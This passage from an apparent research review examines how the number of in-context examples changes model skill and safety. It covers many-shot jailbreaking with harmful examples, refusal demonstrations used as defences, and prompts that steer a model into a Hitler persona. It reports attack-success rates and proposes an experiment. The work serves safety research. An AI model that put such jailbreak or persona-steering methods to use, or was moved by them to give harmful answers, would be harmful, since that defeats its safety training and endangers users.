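These numbers are invented, but they show that broad misbehaviour can rise and then fall even in a model that follows the evidence perfectly. The first few examples rule out the ordinary assistant, and the rest gradually show that the recklessness concerns only money. This would fit Anil and colleagues' finding that more varied harmful examples spread the behaviour further, but it would not explain why refusals rose.

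Prompt length is a less likely explanation. The harmful answers in the examples average about 34 words, so 64 of them with their questions probably take up several thousand tokens, far fewer than in the prompts where Kim and colleagues saw harmful responses dip. Nearly all the generated answers also seem to have stayed coherent. But a few hundred irrelevant tokens can shorten a model's reasoning, so length could still be the cause. The level curve for false beliefs doesn't rule it out, because those examples are shorter.

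The explanations make different predictions for experiments that nobody has reported.

| Cause of the fall | Financial questions after 64 examples | 8 examples padded to the length of 64 | New sets of 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a test or attack | Bad advice falls too | No fall | Fall remains |
| The examples point to a narrow pattern | Bad advice stays common | No fall | Fall remains |
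| The prompt is too long | Bad advice falls too | Same fall | Fall remains |
| The set of examples was unusual | No clear prediction | No fall | Fall mostly disappears |

The pattern may have more than one cause. The view that examples disturb a good default best fits the start of the financial curve, since two examples had as much effect as eight, but it doesn't specifically explain why the effect later wore off.

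### Examples of refusal

Examples can also make a model safer, for instance by pairing harmful requests with answers that decline them. Recent studies of these refusal demonstrations measure compliance with harmful requests rather than broad misbehaviour, and mostly use small models.

Two well-chosen refusals in the prompt block almost as many jailbreaking attacks as four. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a store of more than 50,000 refusals and picked the ones that most resembled each incoming request. Averaged over three small models and two jailbreaking methods, attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time with no defence, 18.5% with two refusals, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. The prompt also told the model to answer safely, so the refusals don't account for the whole drop. A safety reminder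 without examples lowered the success rate to about 35%.

Refusals worked much better when they were chosen to match the request. Against one of the two methods, matched refusals lowered the success rate from 53.4% to 20.4%, while a fixed set lowered it only to about 41%.

Position can matter even more. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one refusal to prompts with 32 harmful examples. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with requests from HarmBench.

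| Position of the refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the final request | 4.2% |

A different defence with ten safe examples left the rate at 55.0%. The refusal at the end still worked when the attack grew to 256 harmful examples, keeping the attack's success rate to at most 4.2% in all four models tested.

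The evidence view explains how one refusal can outweigh 32 harmful answers, but not why the same refusal barely worked at the start of the prompt. If each harmful example multiplies the odds on a harmful pattern by 1.1, then 32 of them multiply the odds by 21. A single refusal could divide the odds by 90, if an ordinary assistant would refuse 90% of the time and the harmful pattern would do so only 1% of the time. This calculation gives the same result wherever the refusal appears. Anil and colleagues also saw a weak effect when they put refusals in front of a many-shot attack. Models evidently give much more weight to the end of the prompt.

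This study's results for undefended models also show how the number of examples affects compliance, though not broad misbehaviour. As the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples, its success rate against Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, while its success rate against Llama was highest at 64 examples. These figures need checking, because the paper's main results give the same two maximum rates for attacks with 32 examples.

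A few correct examples also reduce broad misbehaviour. When Afonin and colleagues made a quarter of the statements in the prompt true, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's responses that were misaligned fell from 24.2% to 7.9%. With half of the statements true, it fell to 1.6%.

However, example refusals can also make a model less safe. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined three refusals with one of two safety instructions. One described the model as a safe assistant, and the other described safe answers as its task. On one set of jailbreak attempts, the refusals raised Qwen-7B-Chat's share of safe answers from 94.6% to 99.1% with the first instruction but lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9% with the second. Three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, lowered it further with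 the second instruction, to 75.3%. The content of the refusals therefore can't be the whole cause, and the examples seem instead to have disturbed a defence that already worked.

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples help with the first kind of instruction and hurt with the second. Their averages over four test sets don't fully support this, because example refusals slightly lowered safety with the first instruction too, by 0.9 points. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode became less safe with both instructions, losing 13.2 and 15.9 points on the set of attempts above. All their tests used three examples, so the results don't show whether more would have helped.

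A defence against harmful requests is of limited use if it also makes the model refuse harmless ones. Placing a single refusal at the end of the prompt had little effect on harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.2% of the safe requests with the added refusal and 9.0% without it. A defence that fine-tuned the model instead raised the figure to 28.0%.

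*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open models and found that in-context examples usually balanced safety and usefulness better than stricter defences. But when the prompt contained no jailbreak, demonstrations of refusal reduced compliance with unsafe requests in three models and increased it in the other three, including from 28% to 35% in Mistral 7B. None of these studies reports how the refusal rate for harmless requests changes as the number of refusal examples grows.

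## Whether one account covers skill and safety

A single account of shot-count curves would have to explain why Gemini's translated programs compile less often after 25 examples and why Claude 2.0's harmful answers were still increasing at 256. Each of the four views explains some of these results. We can compare them most clearly by changing one feature of the prompt at a time and working out what each one predicts.

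### Five changes to a prompt

| Change | Examples are evidence | Length does the damage | Examples disturb a good default | The test made the peak | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer examples, same number | Better if the extra text informs, otherwise no change | Worse, with an earlier peak | No change unless the extra text invites copying | No real change | Partly |
| Neutral text in place of surplus examples | Loses whatever they taught | Same loss | Loss disappears | No real loss either way | Only in related tasks |
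| First example added | Gain, unless it misleads | Almost no change | Largest loss | Gain or loss, depending on the draw | Yes |
| Better default without examples | Smaller gain | Same cost, less gain to offset it | Larger loss | No real change | Yes, within one model |
| Harmful examples in place of helpful ones | Harmful answers rise steadily | Little difference at equal length | Refusals weaken at once, then level off | Rise shrinks under a stricter judge | Yes, with conflicting results |

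*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* provides the closest test of making examples longer while keeping their number fixed. Ministral 3 8B's mathematics score collapsed when three much longer examples from harder problems replaced three random ones. In three other pairings of model and task, the same switch changed scores by only −3.8 to +2.8 points. These pairings show that the collapse was not typical, but they are weak evidence against the length view because the paper gives prompt lengths only for the pairing that collapsed.

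Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, instead fixed the length of the prompt and compared many short examples with a few long ones. On Beat the AI, a set of deliberately difficult reading questions, the shortest examples worked best for all six models. Measured by word overlap with the correct answers, Phi-4 scored 42.4 with no examples, 48.2 with eight long ones and 66.0 with 51 short ones that took up roughly the same space. The number of examples clearly mattered even when their total length stayed about the same.

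The pattern was weaker on Natural Questions, where each example includes much more text. The shortest examples still worked best for three of four models, but the best prompts often contained only a few of them, and Gemma 3 4B did best with a single medium-length example. Perez and colleagues suggest that the harm from extra text cancelled the benefit of extra examples.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) provides the most informative results on neutral text. The task was to find a four-digit code for a given noun, such as "river", in a long prompt. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the code, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When the surrounding text instead consisted of statements giving codes for various nouns, accuracy fell to 11% to 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same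 noun. In shorter prompts, statements that shared only the format reduced accuracy very little.

If this carries over to demonstrations, an example would do the most harm when it closely resembles the new case but has a different answer. That fits Ministral's tendency to answer a similar example's question instead of the new one. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o got worse at sorting requirements, because those examples showed which label to use rather than giving competing answers to one question.

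Liu also weakens the best evidence for a pure length effect. Du and colleagues masked the filler so that a model could not use it, and accuracy still fell. In Liu's retrieval task, masking the filler cut accuracy to about 50% at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did almost no harm when the model could see it. Masking may itself lower accuracy, because it leaves a long gap between positions, which is rare in training. Blank space also did more harm than neutral text on MMLU exam questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

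The length view is still plausible in a narrower form, in which length lowers accuracy only slightly when a model just has to find something and more when it has to reason. Liu's models are small, and the exam test with visible text stopped at 4,096 tokens. With 30,000 tokens of ordinary essays, Llama 3.1 8B did lose accuracy on the same exam.

The content of padding also matters when models operate software tools. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano did best with coherent but irrelevant text, worse with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Demonstrations resemble descriptions of other tasks more than they resemble essays or blanks.

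The disturbance view best explains the effect of the first example and changes to a model's default. Rostami found that nearly all the damage in three vision-language models came with the first example. In the leg-counting test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, the same examples helped a model where its default was wrong and hurt it where its default was right. The evidence view has trouble explaining why performance fell there, because the examples were correct and included ordinary animals.

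Experiments that replaced helpful examples with harmful ones have given conflicting results. The content of the examples had a large effect on Claude 2.0, but Kim and colleagues found that the harmful-response rate followed prompt length more closely than the number or harmfulness of the examples.

### Information and length in every example

The simplest way to combine two of the views comes from Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023). In *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, they suggested that each added example helps by giving the model more information but hurts by making the prompt longer and so less like the text the model was trained on. Performance rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

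They offered this as speculation about irregular accuracy curves. Cerebras-GPT 6.7B, for instance, judged the sentiment of short phrases with 71.5% accuracy given 8 examples per class, 83.1% given 16 and 79.8% given 32. On film reviews with five levels of sentiment, its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. GPT-3 did best with 2 examples per class on two datasets, 8 on two others and 32 on a fifth.

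Zhao, Pang and colleagues did not vary length separately from the number of examples, so their curves can't confirm the explanation. GPT-3's context window was also only 2,048 tokens, so length is a doubtful cause. If those prompts looked unlike training text, the repeated format may have been the reason. Zhao, Pang and colleagues propose choosing the number of examples by testing several numbers on a small sample. This method doesn't depend on the explanation, and it improved accuracy by a relative 4.6% on average.

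A small model makes the conjecture precise. The formula and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from data:

log-odds of success = a + b ln(1 + n) − c n

Here n is the number of examples and a sets how well the model does without any. The term with b is the benefit of information, which shrinks with each new example, and c is the cost of one example's length. Another example helps as long as b / (1 + n) is larger than c, so the peak is at

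n = b / c − 1

When b is 0.5 and c is 0.02, the peak is at 24 examples. If length causes the harm, doubling the length of each example without adding information doubles c to 0.04 and moves the peak to 11 or 12 examples. The table gives the success rate when a is 0.

| Examples | 0 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original length | 50% | 69% | 74% | 76% | 72% | 58% |
| Double length | 50% | 67% | 69% | 66% | 49% | 16% |

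The peak depends only on the ratio of b to c. If the longer examples also contain twice as much useful information, b doubles too and the peak stays at 24. An experimenter who lengthens examples by adding worked reasoning therefore can't use the peak's position to measure how much the added length hurts.

The formula also accounts for the advantage of short examples when total prompt length is fixed. Length then does the same total harm to every prompt, so the prompt with the most examples should perform best. This prediction fits the results on Beat the AI well and those on Natural Questions less well.

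A better default raises a, which lifts the whole curve without changing where it peaks. To explain why capable models often peak early, we also have to assume that they have less to learn from each example. If b falls to 0.1, the peak moves to 4 examples, and if b is smaller than c, every example does harm. This extra assumption is plausible, but the disturbance view explains the same pattern without assuming that length itself does harm.

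The formula doesn't fit sudden losses. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% with one example, a drop of about 3 in log-odds. To produce that drop, c would have to be at least 3, and a second example would then push accuracy below 4%, but the model scored 61% with two. The formula needs a separate penalty for having any example at all. It also can't produce a curve that falls and then rises, like GPT-3's on LAMBADA, because each new example adds less benefit than the last but does the same harm.

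### Recognising a task and learning one

Lin and Lee explain a fall followed by a rise without using length. The prediction of their ideal predictor is a weighted average over the groups of tasks it met in training:

prediction = Σ (weight of a group) × (current estimate within that group)

The first few examples mainly change the weights, which amounts to recognising a known task, while later examples mainly change the estimates, which amounts to learning a new task.

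Lin and Lee prove that error must rise at some point if the group of tasks that the examples most resemble gives a larger error than the predictor had with no examples, and if the tasks within each group are similar enough. In one of their simulations, the weight on the wrong group kept increasing up to 32 examples, after which learning had the larger effect.

In their small example with GPT-3.5, the prompt showed the question "What is the color of apple?" and its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but the one correct example led it to recognise the wrong task, and it replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

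Lin and Lee's experiment with GPT-4 is more useful for comparing skill with safety. All the examples followed a modified rule of addition, and they checked the answers against both the ordinary rule and the modified one. The table converts their error rates into the share of answers that match each rule.

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
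| Modified rule | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary addition peaks at two examples, while the share of the same answers that follow the modified rule rises throughout. GPT-4 first inferred from the examples that the task was addition, then learned the modified rule. A researcher who counted ordinary addition as the skill would report over-prompting, and one who counted the modified rule as unwanted behaviour would report a steady loss of control.

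This suggests one reason why safety curves rise more often than skill curves. Many-shot jailbreaking tests usually measure the behaviour that the examples show, so each added example gives more evidence for it. Broad misbehaviour is related to, but not the same as, what the examples show, so its rate can rise and later fall.

The theory explains a late decline only when the examples teach something other than the behaviour the test rewards, so it doesn't cover the decline in code translation.

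### Examples, steering and training as updates to one belief

Bigelow and colleagues go further and treat examples and changes to a model's internal state as updates to the same belief. Their formula adds everything up in log-odds:

ln odds of a persona = steering + prior + γ × n^β

Setting the log-odds to zero, where the persona and its alternative are equally likely, gives the tipping point:

n = ( −(steering + prior) / γ )^(1/β)

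Suppose the prior log-odds are −8, γ is 1 and β is 0.5. Without steering, the tipping point is 64 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers it to 36, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 100.

Most of the tests used personas, but one comes closer to testing skill. Bigelow and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B classify sentences from financial news after switching the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to learn the new labels from examples. They found similar results, which directly supports using one formula for a learned skill and for behaviour that safety training suppresses. But the model's default answers are wrong when the labels are switched, which left examples a lot of room to help. And since γ and β are positive, the formula can't describe a decline. Steering also stopped working as expected when it was very strong, and it had no clear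 effect on Phi-4-mini.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues extended this account to fine-tuning in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. They filled prompts with harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as the assistant's own answers. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time after about six facts, and the rate rose with the number of facts in close agreement with Bigelow and colleagues' formula. The model's score for alignment with human values, measured on five unrelated questions, fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53, although none of the facts concerned ethics or politics. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds produced no such change with up to 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues infer that the facts have to identify a character the model has already learned well.

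They then treated fine-tuning as another term in the sum:

ln odds = prior + effect of fine-tuning + effect of examples

Examples of ordinary assistant answers partly undid the persona in GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the same kind of facts. The examples restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, as we would expect if more training shifts the starting odds further.

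In the lightly trained versions, 4 or 8 ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more common, and only larger numbers made it less common. This does not fit an account in which each answer simply adds evidence for the assistant, because the persona should then have declined from the start. Berczi and colleagues suspect that the model first responded to the question-and-answer format's resemblance to its fine-tuning data. That is close to Lin and Lee's account, in which a few examples can lead a model to identify the wrong task. Berczi and colleagues do not report the size of the early rise, and each data point is based on five questions asked 20 times, so the result needs to be replicated.

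### Length and harmful answers

For harmful answers, length could work in either direction. It could weaken refusal, which would add to the effect of the examples, or weaken the model's ability to follow a pattern or complete a task, which would work against it. In the illustrative formula, the two effects combine into a single term:

log-odds of a harmful answer = a + b ln(1 + n) + (r − f) n

Each example's length weakens refusal by r and pattern-following by f. The figures below are invented, with a = −5 and b = 1.

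| Examples | 0 | 25 | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal weakens more (r − f = 0.01) | 0.7% | 18% | 65% | 96% |
| The two effects cancel | 0.7% | 15% | 40% | 63% |
| Pattern-following weakens more (r − f = −0.01) | 0.7% | 12% | 20% | 12% |

A lower harmful-response rate in a very long prompt therefore does not always mean that the model has become safer. In the last case, the model has become less competent, and its refusals are no stronger than before and may be weaker.

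Real models seem to differ in whether longer prompts make them refuse more or less. With up to 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful tasks more often and Grok 4 Fast refused them less often, while both got worse at harmless tasks. The direction can also change within one model. Hadeliya and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, though its ability continued to decline. A constant value of r − f can't produce that reversal, or the curve that Kim and colleagues saw rise, fall and rise again as prompts grew.

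### Whether to call it one account

The case for a single account is that the same factors affect both skill and safety. Examples shift a model towards the behaviour they show, whether that is using a new set of labels or adopting a harmful persona. In both cases, it matters how likely the model was to behave that way without the examples. Long prompts can also change both skill and refusal. A developer who measured these effects in a given model could in principle use the results to predict both a peak in accuracy and a failure of safety training.

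However, skill and safety can depend on the same factors and still change differently as demonstrations are added. If longer prompts make two models less skilled, but make one refuse more and the other refuse less, we can't infer the effect of length on safety from its effect on skill. An account of both behaviours could then use the same terms, but it would need separate values for each.

The list of effects to explain also keeps growing. A formula that covers the results so far would need a benefit from information, a harm from length, a penalty for the first example, a way for the model to recognise the wrong task, and an effect of length on refusal that can change direction. Most shot-count curves have only five to eight points. A formula with that many adjustable terms could fit nearly any of them, so a good fit would be very weak evidence that the formula is right.

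Arora and colleagues found that prediction separated their formulas much more clearly than fitting did. When they fitted four formulas to the whole of each curve from their small trained models, the average errors were all between 2.7% and 2.8%. When they predicted most of each curve from its start, the errors ranged from 4.9% to 11.4%.

By that standard, no single account covers both skill and safety yet. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts results successfully, but only where examples keep helping. Zhao, Pang and colleagues' conjecture allows for a decline but has not yielded numerical predictions. Combining the two usefully describes what to measure, but the combination would become a theory only if values measured on skill predicted results on safety.

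### An experiment that could decide

The experiment should use a factorial design, which varies the number of examples and the length of the prompt independently. The same model would get prompts with 0, 1, 8 or 64 examples, each padded with neutral text to 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The padding should be ordinary sentences, because blank space and masking may do damage of their own. It should come before the examples, so that the examples stay next to the new case.

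Each of these 12 combinations would be run on three kinds of task:

- a classification task that the model already does well
- the same task with switched labels, so that the default is wrong
- harmful requests, with examples of harmful answers

The experiment needs 144,000 answers, because each of the 36 conditions uses 20 sets of examples and 200 test cases. That is more than the 90,000 in the code translation study but of the same order of magnitude. The prompts would total about 8 billion tokens and cost about $65,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million, not counting the answers. The cost would be much lower if the 200 test cases shared each cached prompt.

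For harmful requests, a judge should distinguish between refusals, confused answers and answers that would help someone do harm. The model should also attempt harmless versions of the same requests, so that researchers don't mistake a loss of ability for safety. With an open-weight model, researchers could also vary steering, because it changes the starting odds without adding text.

If 64 examples do worse than 8 only when the prompt also gets longer, length causes the decline. If they do worse at the same total length, and only on the task where the model's default behavior is already good, the examples themselves disrupt that behavior. A large loss with one example at every prompt length would also suggest that the examples are the cause.

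To test whether one account covers both skill and safety, researchers would estimate the effects of the number of examples and prompt length from the two classification tasks alone. They would then measure the harmful-response rate with no examples in the shortest prompt, to set the starting odds, and predict the rates for the other 11 combinations without adjusting anything else. If these predictions were about as accurate as those from a formula fitted to part of the harmful-response data, one account would be enough. If the predicted length effect were in the wrong direction, skill and safety would need separate accounts, even if examples add evidence in the same way for both.
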